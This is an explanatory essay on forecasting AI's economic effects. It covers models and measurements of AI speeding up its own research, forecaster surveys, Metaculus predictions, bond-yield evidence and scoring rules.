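Growth forecasts for 2030 depend mainly on how widely people will use AI for the work it can do, and how much it will improve that work. For 2100, the speed of adoption matters much less, and forecasts depend mainly on whether there will still be a large group of tasks that AI cannot do. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* attributes the gap between high and low growth forecasts largely to disagreement of this kind, because AI researchers expect AGI and most economists do not. Even forecasters who agree on AGI can differ greatly over growth if they assume different elasticities of substitution between tasks. If AI makes 90% of tasks free, output rises tenfold at an elasticity of 0.5 but only slightly more than doubles at 0.25.

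## Forecasts of AI speeding up its own development

Forecasts of rapid change depend mainly on research feedback, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. Without it, AI improves only as fast as companies add researchers, chips and money. If the feedback is strong, several years of progress could take a few months, and the AI assumed in models of explosive growth could arrive long before past trends suggest.

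*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), written mostly at Google DeepMind, divides the recent growth in AI's "effective compute" into three parts. The computing power that a dollar buys grows about 1.5-fold a year, spending on computing power grows 2.5-fold, and the efficiency of AI software grows threefold. Together these multiply to about elevenfold a year, which the paper rounds down to ten. Adding chips requires factories, power stations and investors, but better software can run on the chips a company already has, so software could improve much more suddenly. *Three types of intelligence explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill) distinguishes the feedback loop in which AI improves AI software from two others, in which AI designs better chips or helps to manufacture more of them.

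A runaway version of the process is called an intelligence explosion, while "recursive self-improvement" is a looser term. According to a research note from METR (2026), some people use it for any feedback from AI to AI research, some only for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, and others only for AI that improves itself without human help. People who agree on the facts can therefore give different answers about whether recursive self-improvement has begun.

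### How strong the feedback has to be

Research gets harder as people use up the easy discoveries, so progress accelerates only if AI improves faster than the remaining problems get harder. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, argue that it might. Their argument depends on *r*, the number of times software quality doubles when cumulative research effort (all the research done so far) doubles. Quality here means efficiency, so it doubles when training an equally capable model takes half as much computing power.

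If *r* is 1.2, one doubling of effort produces 1.2 doublings of quality. A single doubling of quality then requires cumulative effort to grow by a factor of 2^(1/1.2), or about 1.78. For any *r*, the factor is 2^(1/*r*), and each doubling of quality takes that many times as much research as the one before. Suppose that AI does all the research, and that software twice as good does twice as much of it in a day. The time needed for each doubling, compared with the last, is then

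2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

Each doubling takes less time than the last when *r* is above 1, and more time when *r* is below 1.

| *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings if the first takes a month |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 times | about 4½ years |
| 1 | the same | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | 6.3 months |
| 2 | 0.71 times | 3.3 months |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient, an increase equal to three years of growth in effective compute at the recent rate. At *r* = 1.2, each doubling takes about 0.89 times as long as the one before, so an infinite number of them would take about nine times as long as the first (1/(1 − 0.89)). At *r* = 0.7, automation could speed up research considerably at first, but progress would then slow down.

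Researchers can estimate *r* from historical data. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) shows that when progress is steady, *r* equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. The paper assumes that both have roughly tripled each year, so *r* = ln 3 / ln 3 = 1, exactly on the boundary. But it also cites an estimate that efficiency grows tenfold a year when every stage of training is included, which would make *r* about 2.1. If efficiency tripled while research effort grew fourfold, *r* would be only 0.8. The historical data therefore don't show whether the process would accelerate. They also mostly describe human researchers, who may run into different difficulties from AI.

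### What would slow it down

No real process can complete an infinite number of doublings. As with economic growth, practical obstacles would probably slow progress well before physical limits did. Genewein and colleagues expect such obstacles to turn runaway growth into an S-shaped curve, which rises steeply and then levels off, but they say nobody knows where it would start to level off.

One obstacle to AI speeding up its own development is that researchers test ideas by training models, which takes a lot of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research computing power in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs. A million AI researchers might choose better experiments than a thousand human researchers, but they could not run a thousand times as many on the same chips. Economists have tried to measure how much extra thinking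 can make up for fewer experiments, but the results are inconclusive.

Software improvements may also depend on having more chips. One study found that the efficiency of the first stage of training improved 2.5-fold a year in the largest models but only 1.5-fold in small ones. If many discoveries work only at a large scale, a company with a fixed number of chips would benefit less from them. The parts that improve least can also limit software progress, as they limit economic growth. If two necessary stages of training each use half of the computing power, and AI cuts the computing power needed for one of them to almost nothing, overall efficiency only about doubles.

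Time is a further limit, because training a new system takes months. Eth and Davidson find possible ways around both training time and costly experiments. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gives more importance to "generation time", the time one trip around the loop takes. The formula above assumes that every small improvement immediately speeds up the search for the next. If a new generation instead takes at least a month, growth can't become infinite on any particular date. It may still be faster than exponential, because each generation can bring a bigger gain than the last. The paper concludes that truly runaway growth is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest.

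AI may also lack suitable training data. It can generate mathematics problems, check the answers and train on the correct ones, but most work has no such reliable check. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* argues that AI will probably need new methods to learn from as few examples as people do. A shortage of data might slow progress in medicine or management more than in programming, where AI can test its own work.

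### Davidson and Houlden's simulation

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, used a simulation to turn these considerations into probabilities. It begins when AI can fully automate AI research, and estimates how much progress would follow from better software alone. They gave a range to each of three uncertain inputs:

- Automation initially makes software progress 2 to 32 times as fast as it has been.
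- The value of *r* is between 0.4 and 3.6.
- Software can improve by the equivalent of 6 to 16 years of recent AI progress before it reaches effective limits.

Within each range, intervals spanning the same ratio are equally likely, so an initial speed-up of 2 to 4 times is as likely as one of 16 to 32 times. The midpoints of the three ranges are 8, 1.2 and about 10 years. A Monte Carlo simulation draws a value from each range, calculates how progress would unfold, and repeats this many times. The estimated probability of an outcome is the share of runs in which it occurs.

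Davidson and Houlden estimated about a 60% chance of more than three years of AI progress in less than one year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten years of progress in that time. Both forecasts are conditional on full automation, which is where their simulation starts.

The chosen ranges largely explain the results. They give a 58% chance that *r* is above 1, so accelerating progress is somewhat more likely than not before the simulation runs. At the midpoints of the ranges, software efficiency would at first double about once a month instead of every seven and a half months, and ten years of progress could take less than nine months. But only 48% of draws allow ten years of progress before software reaches its limits, so the probability of such a large jump cannot exceed 48%.

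Critics objected most to the range for those limits. Davidson had asked various people how far software might improve beyond the efficiency of the human brain, then had others review the answers. In a discussion of the paper, he agreed that these estimates were especially speculative and that a much wider range would be reasonable, with more probability on very dramatic outcomes. For example, a range of 3 to 32 years has the same midpoint as 6 to 16, but gives a 29% chance that software could improve by more than 16 years' worth of progress, which the original range rules out. A wider range also makes it more likely that progress stops early. The 60% and 20% are best read as a summary of the two researchers' beliefs, because the data don't determine the ranges.

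### From judgments to dates

Davidson and Houlden forecast what would follow automation, and the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, also forecasts when automation will happen. Its model extends the trend in the length of software tasks that AI can complete until AI can take over all of a company's coding. It then estimates how good AI will become at choosing which experiments to run, and accounts for how each improvement affects the pace of later ones. Like Davidson and Houlden, the group gives a range to every uncertain quantity and estimates probabilities by simulating many futures.

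Some of the most important inputs are judgments that trends can't settle, such as how long a task AI must be able to complete before it can automate coding. Suppose AI can now complete tasks that take a person three hours with 80% reliability, about the level METR reported in May 2026, and that this task length doubles every four months. If automating coding requires month-long tasks, or about 167 working hours, AI would need 5.8 more doublings, which would take about two years. If it requires year-long tasks, AI would need just over three years. With a doubling time of seven months, the two answers become about three and a half years and five and a half years. A forecaster has to decide how likely each combination is, and those decisions create much of the spread in the final distribution.

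People at AI companies tend to expect early dates. In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor without human help. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Both companies stand to gain if people expect rapid progress.

### A pilot survey of the feedback and its effects

METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked outside forecasters about AI speeding up its own development in a pilot survey published in August 2025. The participants were 10 superforecasters and 8 people with experience of AI research or of forecasting AI progress, whom METR calls experts. In the main question, they estimated the chance that effective compute would grow by as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024, which would make progress three times as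 fast as before.

The median expert put the chance at 20% and the median superforecaster at 8%. Both groups thought that computing power was unlikely to grow much faster, and that improvements made after a model's initial training were the most likely source of any acceleration.

Participants then forecast how likely acceleration would be given several kinds of evidence. When asked to assume that AI would outperform human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects, the superforecasters raised their median forecast to 18%, while the experts' median hardly changed, at 20.5%. The two groups therefore disagreed about acceleration largely because they disagreed about whether AI would reach that level. Success on a test of day-long research tasks would have given participants little new information, because many already expected AI to pass it by 2027.

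The experts in the survey thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers. This is close to Davidson and Houlden's estimate of 60%, which also assumes full automation. Some superforecasters remained much more sceptical even under this condition.

The two groups disagreed far more about AI's impact on society. METR asked about four extreme events, including global energy use doubling or halving within a year and disasters on the scale of COVID-19. The median expert gave each event a chance above 18%, while the median superforecaster gave each less than 0.5%. Both groups gave higher estimates for scenarios in which AI progress became three or ten times as fast, but the gap remained.

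Their explanations suggest that the two groups differed because the experts generally assumed that a threefold acceleration meant AGI had arrived, and that AGI would massively change energy use. The superforecasters were divided about whether such an acceleration meant AGI, and they doubted that AGI would change energy use that much, because of physical obstacles and because people would likely intervene. The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues also disagreed more about AI's effects than about its progress. The exact medians mean little, because there were only 18 participants and their answers to several questions differed by orders of magnitude. But the gap between the groups' forecasts of AI's effects on society is so large that sampling error is unlikely to explain all of it.

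### Measuring the loop in 2026

By 2026, researchers could begin to compare such forecasts with measurements. Cunningham and colleagues looked for the point at which AI progress would keep accelerating even if a company stopped adding people and chips. They multiply three quantities:

*r* × capability gained from better software × extra research from greater capability

Progress accelerates on its own if the product is above 1. The measure of capability is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points. If *r* is 1, reaching the threshold requires those 4.5 points to roughly double research effort, so each point has to add about 15% more research.

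The team found little direct evidence of how much each point raises productivity, but made a rough estimate from Anthropic's models. Their scores rose by 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8 in 2026. Anthropic's engineers reported that AI had made them about four times as productive. If the rise in scores accounted for that entire gain, each point raised productivity by about 9%, which is well below the threshold.

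This result could easily change. The researchers think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. METR's survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would make each point worth only 2% to 4%. On the other hand, if *r* were 2.1, the threshold would fall to about 7%, below the 9% estimate. Recent points may also be worth more than earlier ones. For example, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Two members of the team wrote in their note for METR that they could not rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

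Other measurements suggest that AI's contribution is growing but uneven. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison of research decisions from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, in which Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. Lines of code merged per engineer per day also rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, although more code doesn't necessarily mean more progress.

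A test by METR gave less support to forecasts of fast change. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, six AI models, each allowed to spend up to $10,000, made only small contributions to speeding up the training of a small language model. Volunteers had already made that training 33 times as fast. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare such systems to a robot that helps pick apples. It may clear the low branches quickly and then be much less useful, so an early burst of discoveries is weak evidence that the pace will last.

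### Naam's case against an explosion

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), the technologist and novelist Ramez Naam argued that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues' main estimate implies that it would need to be less than twice as strong (15% against 9%). But if AI has made researchers only 1.4 to 2 times as productive, the loop would need to be about 3.5 to 7 times stronger, which is much closer to Naam's range. Much of the difference may therefore depend on how much AI now helps researchers.

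Naam's most direct evidence comes from OpenAI's records of its own research. Without help, OpenAI's models completed 86% of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. He estimates that they were 80% reliable on tasks of roughly 15 minutes, compared with three hours for Claude Mythos Preview on METR's software tests. He also notes that a chart from Anthropic shows AI collaborating on or leading more than 90% of the company's research tasks, but completing none of them autonomously.

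Going from 15 minutes to three hours takes only 3.6 doublings, or about 14 months if task length doubles every four months. OpenAI's results for July are stronger evidence for Naam, because they were similar to the average for the first seven months of the year. If the length of real research tasks that AI can handle isn't growing, the benchmark trend may be a poor guide to when companies can automate research. But seven months at a single company is a short record, and AI can speed up research long before it can work alone.

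Other critics argue that progress is getting more expensive. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* describes work by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who found that each unit of AI progress has required more research spending than the last and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel replies that AI went from unreliable arithmetic in 2023 to solving a famous open problem in 2026. He thinks AI research resembles mathematics because both reward enormous persistence in trying many fairly easy ideas. The comparison is plausible for software that AI can test quickly, but less convincing for ideas that require a long and expensive training run.

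### METR's investigation of Anthropic

Naam also argued that AI progress had shown no sign of accelerating. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) challenged this in November with data from unreleased models. Over eleven weeks, METR's staff interviewed employees and examined internal records. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, although they would not have been surprised if the speedup had been closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

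The main evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores since October 2025 have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and guessed that AI had caused most of it, perhaps 80%.

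This is faster than some informed observers had expected. thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. thezvi adds that a naive extrapolation would put fully autonomous self-improvement less than a year away.

METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a report from a little-known news site. When METR included models from every developer, the figure was 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

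Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted this drawback in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), but said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and help others go faster. METR saw no evidence of major bottlenecks ahead, but the redactions also cover its analysis of bottlenecks.

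Staff who used Anthropic's best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, while the company's overall progress only doubled. The self-reports may be exaggerated, but weak links, the tasks that AI speeds up least, could also produce this gap. If AI made half of the work 12 times as fast and left the other half unchanged, the work as a whole would go about 1.8 times as fast.

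The reported gain was twice what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a real doubling of research effort would be enough for self-sustaining acceleration if the newer model scored less than about 4.5 points higher. People feeling twice as productive is much weaker evidence, particularly since their work is only one part of the research.

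Progress could also double in speed without the feedback loop being self-sustaining. Anthropic was still adding staff and chips, and AI can raise the pace of research to a new level without making it rise indefinitely. A better test would be whether the pace keeps increasing as growth in staff and computing power slows.

### Faster AI research and the rest of society

Even a self-sustaining acceleration might stay mostly within AI research. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the "narrow" capabilities that help to improve AI from the "broad" ones that are useful across the economy. The acceleration needs only the narrow ones to improve to sustain itself. The researchers consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term, with the fastest progress in software, games and mathematics, where AI can easily check its answers.

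AI that speeds up its own development could improve very quickly on research benchmarks while its ability to run a hospital or negotiate a contract improves at an ordinary pace. Faster research might also remove this difference, for example if it led to AI that can learn a new job from a few examples. So even a forecaster who is confident that AI will speed up AI research has to estimate how much of the gain will carry over to other work. The forecasters in METR's pilot survey had no measurements of this, which may be one reason their estimates of the social effects were so far apart.

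## What prediction platforms and bond prices imply

METR's pilot survey drew on only 18 people. On a prediction platform, hundreds or thousands of people can forecast the same event and revise their answers whenever news arrives. Bond investors have large sums at stake, but they don't announce what they expect from AI, so economists have to infer it from bond prices.

### How Metaculus combines and rewards forecasts

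Metaculus is an online platform where volunteers forecast events, with the rules for resolving each question fixed in advance. It combines their forecasts into a Community Prediction, a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. Suppose four people forecast 2040 two years ago and three forecast 2030 last week. The ordinary median is 2040, but if each recent forecast counts twice as much as an old one, the weighted median is 2030. The aggregate can therefore reflect recent news even if many users never update their forecasts, though a few active users can also move it.

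Metaculus uses a proper scoring rule, so users do best on average by stating what they believe. According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, a Peer score compares each user with everyone else who answered the question. Metaculus averages scores over the whole time a question is open, which rewards users for being right early. Tournaments also offer prize money. Metaculus often hides the Community Prediction at the start so that users can't copy it.

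These rewards are weaker for distant events. Someone who forecasts economic growth in the 2040s will wait about two decades for a score, and may care more about questions that resolve next month.

### Metaculus forecasts of general AI and its effects

On 26 July 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus for the first general AI system was October 2032, from about 1,900 forecasters. The median for a "weakly general" system, which has to pass easier tests, was August 2028, from about 1,800 forecasters.

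To count as general, a single system must pass a Turing test in which the judges try to expose it as a machine, have general robotic abilities and do well on a set of knowledge tests. The system only has to demonstrate these abilities, whereas LEAP's definition of AGI also sets a limit on cost. Experts' median date for AGI under LEAP's definition was 2050.

The two Metaculus medians are just over four years apart. This gap only roughly indicates how long forecasters expect the step from weakly general to general AI to take, because the two questions have different forecasters and the difference between two medians need not equal the median of the differences.

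The median forecast date for general AI has moved both earlier and later around the release of new models. Andrews and Farboodi (2025, updated July 2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, tracked it around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which leading companies released major AI models. It moved earlier around 17 of them and later around 13, with moves in both directions among the 16 release dates in 2025. Metaculus forecasters' probability that human-level AI would arrive before 2040 rose steeply in 2022 and had passed 95% by the autumn of 2023.

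Far fewer Metaculus users have forecast what general AI would lead to. By 4 June 2026, 344 people had forecast the time between weakly general AI and superintelligence, and 144 had forecast the first year of explosive growth, in which world output would be 30% higher than in any earlier year. Metaculus is therefore much better evidence of its users' views on AI's capability than of their views on its impact.

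### The AI Pathways workshop

In 2023, Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that had just called for a six-month pause in the development of the most advanced AI, held a two-day workshop on policies to reduce the risk from AI. The organisers wrote four scenarios for 2030, which differed in how fast AI took off, whether one actor or several controlled it, and whether companies and countries cooperated or competed. Experienced forecasters and AI specialists then worked out what might lead to each scenario and estimated the probability of those developments.

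One question was whether more than ten organisations would be at the forefront of AI in 2030. An organisation counted if one of its training runs used an amount of computing power within a factor of ten of that used to train transformative AI. The median probability was 51% or 68%, depending on government policy towards computer hardware.

About 20 people took part, and each question received five or six answers on average. With so few answers, one person can account for a gap of this size. For example, if five people answer 30%, 45%, 51%, 68% and 80%, the median is 51%. If the person who answered 45% had answered 70%, the median would be 68%. The organisers warned that the forecasts were not fully authoritative.

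Participants also wrote a detailed story for a scenario called "Pause Perdures". In it, OpenAI develops GPT-5 in mid-2025, and in 2026 terrorists use a similar model to blackmail politicians in several countries. The outcry leads to a treaty that bans very large training runs. OpenAI did release GPT-5 in August 2025, but this hardly makes the rest of the story more likely. Each added detail can only lower the story's probability, so it is an illustration rather than a forecast.

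### Why expectations of AI should raise interest rates

Bond investors lose money if they misjudge the future, so they have a stronger reason to be accurate than most survey respondents do. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023) that long-term real interest rates (rates after subtracting inflation) would rise if investors expected transformative AI.

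People who expect to be much richer in thirty years have little reason to save for that time and may prefer to borrow against their future income. People who expect AI to have killed everyone by then also have no reason to save. In either case, fewer people want to lend and more want to borrow, so borrowers have to offer a higher rate. Economists summarise this with the Ramsey rule:

*r* = ρ + θ*g*

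- *r* is the real interest rate.
- ρ measures impatience, or how much less people value consumption for each year they have to wait. It includes the risk that they won't be alive to enjoy it.
- θ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If θ is 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who is twice as rich.
- *g* is the yearly growth of consumption per person.

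If ρ is 1% and θ is 1, growth of 2% gives a real interest rate of 3%, while growth of 30% gives 31%. A 1% yearly risk of extinction would add about one percentage point to ρ, and so to the interest rate. The usual estimates of θ run from 0.5 to 5, so the same growth forecast can imply very different interest rates.

Chow and colleagues tested the link between growth and interest rates using inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with prices, and professional forecasts from 89 countries. Real rates were higher where forecasters expected faster growth, and higher rates also tended to precede faster growth. These findings support the direction of the effect, but they are weaker evidence about its size under transformative AI, because forecasters did not expect growth anywhere near 30% in any of the countries studied.

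When Chow and colleagues first published the argument in 2023, real interest rates at 30- to 50-year horizons were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or the market was badly wrong.

### How much probability a low rate allows

Low interest rates are strong evidence that investors do not confidently expect transformative AI, but they are much weaker evidence about whether investors give it a modest chance.

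Suppose a bond makes a single payment of $100, adjusted for inflation, in thirty years. If ρ is 1%, θ is 1 and everyone is certain that growth will be 2%, the interest rate is 3% and the bond is worth 100 × e^(−0.03 × 30), or $40.66, today. If everyone is certain of 10% growth, the rate is 11% and the bond is worth only $3.69. Now suppose investors see a 10% chance of 10% growth and a 90% chance of 2%. The price is the average of the two, weighted by probability:

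0.9 × $40.66 + 0.1 × $3.69 = $36.96

A bond bought at that price and held for thirty years earns about 3.3% a year. The next table shows the same calculation for other probabilities.

| Chance of 10% growth instead of 2% | Yearly real rate on a 30-year bond |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.3% |
| 25% | 3.9% |
| 50% | 5.0% |
| 75% | 6.8% |
| 100% | 11.0% |

A 10% chance of faster growth has so little effect because nearly all of the bond's value comes from the future with ordinary growth, when people will still want the money. The chance of faster growth can lower the bond's value by at most a tenth, which over thirty years adds no more than about 0.35 percentage points to the annual rate. Even if the 10% chance were of 30% growth or of extinction, the rate would be no higher than about 3.35%, so no one could tell from this bond's rate which of these futures investors had in mind.

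Putting the average growth rate of 2.8% into the Ramsey rule would give an interest rate of 3.8%, which is too high. The rule assumes that growth is certain, so it does not account for how little an extra dollar is worth in a future where everyone is rich.

### Bond yields around AI releases

Changes in bond prices when news about AI arrives may be more informative than the level of interest rates, because most other influences on rates don't change at the same moments. Andrews and Farboodi therefore studied bond yields around the release dates of models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. They measured yields on ordinary and inflation-linked American government bonds, which are the interest rates implied by the bonds' prices. Their main window ran from 30 trading days (about six weeks) before each release to 30 after.

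Bond yields fell around the releases of impressive AI models, although they should have risen if the releases made investors expect explosive growth or extinction. The average decline was more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and yields stayed lower for weeks. Much of the decline came in the two or three weeks before a release, perhaps because outside experts often had early access to the models.

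The researchers checked whether this was chance by drawing 5,000 sets of random dates, with the same number in each calendar year as the real dates, and measuring how yields moved around them. Movements as large as the real ones were rare in the window of 15 trading days on either side (p = 0.039 after correcting for the number of bonds tested). They were more common in the 30-day window (p = 0.13), so the evidence that yields stay lower for six weeks is weaker.

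Yields fell mainly around the 17 releases after which Metaculus forecasters expected general AI sooner (p = 0.007 in the shorter window). Around the other 13, the change was too small to distinguish from chance. The earliest National Bureau of Economic Research version of Andrews and Farboodi's study covered only releases in 2023 and 2024. Yields also fell around the 2025 releases after which forecasters expected general AI sooner, which makes it less likely that the original result was an accident of the dates they chose.

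One of the dates is the release of GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. Excluding that date, or any other single date, gives similar results, but excluding certain pairs or trios makes the results statistically insignificant.

### Why yields might fall on good news about AI

In a standard model where one typical household sets all prices, lower yields mean that investors expect slower growth or think an extreme outcome is less likely, such as extinction or an abundance so great that money no longer matters. If slower growth alone explained the results, the average release would have to lower expected annual consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points. Thirty such releases would lower it by about 1.5 points, most of the economy's normal growth. Such pessimism is hard to believe, especially in response to faster progress, and Andrews and Farboodi consider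 the model's assumptions implausible.

Another explanation for low interest rates is that the people who buy safe bonds are not the people who will gain from AI. In a model by the economist Caleb Maresca, AI makes shareholders much richer, while households that rely on wages want more safe savings. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth in this model rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. If the model is right, interest rates can be low even when people confidently expect very fast growth.

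The economist Ricardo Caballero proposed a similar mechanism that doesn't require anyone to become poorer. Wealthy households save a larger share of their money, so if they receive most of the gains from AI, total savings increase and interest rates fall.

AI might also make government debt safer. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, by Kung, Paron and Hanno Lustig, points out that faster growth raises American tax revenue much more than it raises government spending. They estimate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth a year would lower yields on ordinary government bonds by about 0.7 points if investors fully took it into account. Around the 17 releases they discuss, the ten-year yield fell by 0.066 points in three days. Their explanation implies that the fall reflects optimism about AI, but by their estimate it would correspond to only about 0.01 points of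 extra growth a year.

Andrews and Farboodi found little support for this explanation in the price of insurance against a US government default, which showed no strong pattern around the releases.

In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), Daniel Björkegren found that bond yields fell around the release of closed models, which only their developers control, but rose around the release of open models, which anyone can download and run. This would fit the idea that interest rates depend on who receives the gains from AI, since open models may spread them more widely. But the companies that release open models also differ in many other ways from those that release closed ones, so openness may not explain the result.

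None of these explains why yields did not rise around the 13 releases when Metaculus forecasters pushed back their dates for general AI. A possible reason is that even those releases contained some good news. The Metaculus probability of human-level AI before 2040 still rose by an average of half a percentage point around them, compared with 1.3 points around the other 17.

The study is reasonable evidence that AI news affects investors' views of the wider economy. It does not show how likely investors think transformative AI is, and the direction of the effect depends on which model of interest rates is correct.

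### Objections to reading prices as probabilities

Interest rates also depend on other forces, such as government debt, ageing populations and central bank policy. Chow and colleagues can reply that these forces could not hide the effect of confident expectations of explosive growth, which is true of a rate of 31% but not of the 0.3-point rise in the example above. If investors in that example also saw a 10% chance that growth would stop, the bond would be worth $40.30 and the rate would return to about 3.0%. A 3% rate is therefore compatible with investors being certain of ordinary growth or seeing a 20% chance that growth will be very different.

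The causes of the recent rise in interest rates are hard to separate. The natural rate of interest, the real rate that would prevail once temporary shocks had passed, has risen by about one percentage point in the United States since 2020. In the bond example, a rise of that size would require a nearly 30% chance of 10% growth. But Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*, found no sign that AI was the cause. Over three-day windows around 26 AI release dates, four estimates of the natural rate fell by a cumulative 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points. News about government budgets explained about a fifth of the rise, and news from the Federal Reserve explained none of it.

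This does not rule out an upward effect from AI, because investors also learn about AI on other days. It also does not independently confirm Andrews and Farboodi's result, because Christensen and Rudebusch took their list of releases from that study.

Central bankers disagree about whether AI will raise or lower interest rates. Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, has raised his estimate of the natural rate modestly because of higher productivity. Kevin Warsh, its chair, expects AI to expand what the economy can produce and hold down inflation, which would allow lower rates.

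Faster growth may also leave people's desire to save unchanged. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". If AI creates new goods that people badly want, such as a treatment for ageing, money could be as valuable to them in a rich future as it is now, and they would keep saving. Chow and colleagues accept this exception and another for people who care only about how their consumption compares with everyone else's, but note that neither would stop the expectation of extinction from raising interest rates. Greater uncertainty about growth could also lower rates, because people save more when they fear a bad outcome.

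Another objection is that people who expect transformative AI can't easily correct a bond price they think is wrong. Few households can borrow for thirty years at the government's rate. A hedge fund can bet on higher rates by borrowing long-term bonds and selling them, and it can profit before transformative AI arrives if other investors change their minds. If the rate on the thirty-year bond then rises from 3% to 4%, the bond loses about 26% of its value and the fund can buy it back at the lower price. But if the rate first falls to 2%, the price rises by 35%, and the fund may have to close its position at a loss before other investors come around. A bet on extinction is even less attractive, because it pays only if others come to expect the disaster early enough for the fund's investors to spend the money.

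Finally, rates may be low because investors have hardly thought about transformative AI, rather than because they have considered it and judged it unlikely. Chow and colleagues reply that most people can be shortsighted without distorting prices, as long as the investors who set those prices look ahead. Yields react to AI releases, which suggests that investors pay some attention to AI, although they might be thinking only of ordinary productivity gains. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), an interview recorded in March, Halperin was still discussing why Silicon Valley's growth expectations had not appeared in interest rates.

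## How to score a forecast of an event that happens once

Survey respondents usually lose nothing if they are wrong, but researchers can still judge their forecasts by scoring them against what happened. This works well for weather forecasts, because there is a new outcome every day. It is much harder for forecasts of AI's effect on society in 2030, because there will be only one outcome to score them against.

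### Three scoring rules

A scoring rule converts a forecaster's stated probabilities and the actual outcome into a number. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the idea to meteorology, where in 1950 Glenn Brier looked for a rule that forecasters could not exploit by misstating their beliefs. All the scores below are penalties, so lower is better.

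The Brier score adds up squared errors:

Brier score = sum of (*p* − *o*)² over all outcomes

Here *p* is the probability given to an outcome, and *o* is 1 if the outcome happened and 0 if not. With three outcomes, the score runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for putting 100% on an outcome that did not happen. For a yes-or-no question, forecasters usually count only the "yes" term, so the worst score is 1.

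To see why this rewards honesty, take someone who believes an event has a 20% chance and states the probability *p*. Their expected penalty is

0.2(1 − *p*)² + 0.8*p*² = (*p* − 0.2)² + 0.16

If someone believes an event has a 20% chance, their expected squared penalty is lowest when they report a *p* of 20%. Reporting 0% or 40% raises it from 0.16 to 0.20. Squaring matters because if the penalty were the plain distance between *p* and the outcome, its expected value would be 0.2 + 0.6*p*, and the same person would do best by reporting 0%. Counting how often forecasts fall on the right side of 50% doesn't encourage people to misreport their beliefs, but it doesn't reward precision either. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) explains that such a rule can't distinguish between forecasts on the same side of the threshold.

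The logarithmic score is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that happened. It is 0.69 for a probability of 50%, 2.3 for 10%, 4.6 for 1%, and infinite if the forecaster called the outcome impossible. Someone who thinks the chance is 20% again minimises their expected penalty by saying 20%. *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) shows that if events are independent, a forecaster's total logarithmic score depends only on the probability they gave to the whole series of outcomes.

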